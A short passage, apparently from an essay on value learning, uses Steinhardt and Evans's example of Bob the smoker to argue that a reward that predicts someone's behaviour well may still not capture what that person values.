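Even a reward that passes every such check may not show what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A reward for smoking correctly predicts his behaviour under many different conditions, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that an assistant acting in Bob's interest shouldn't offer him cigarettes.
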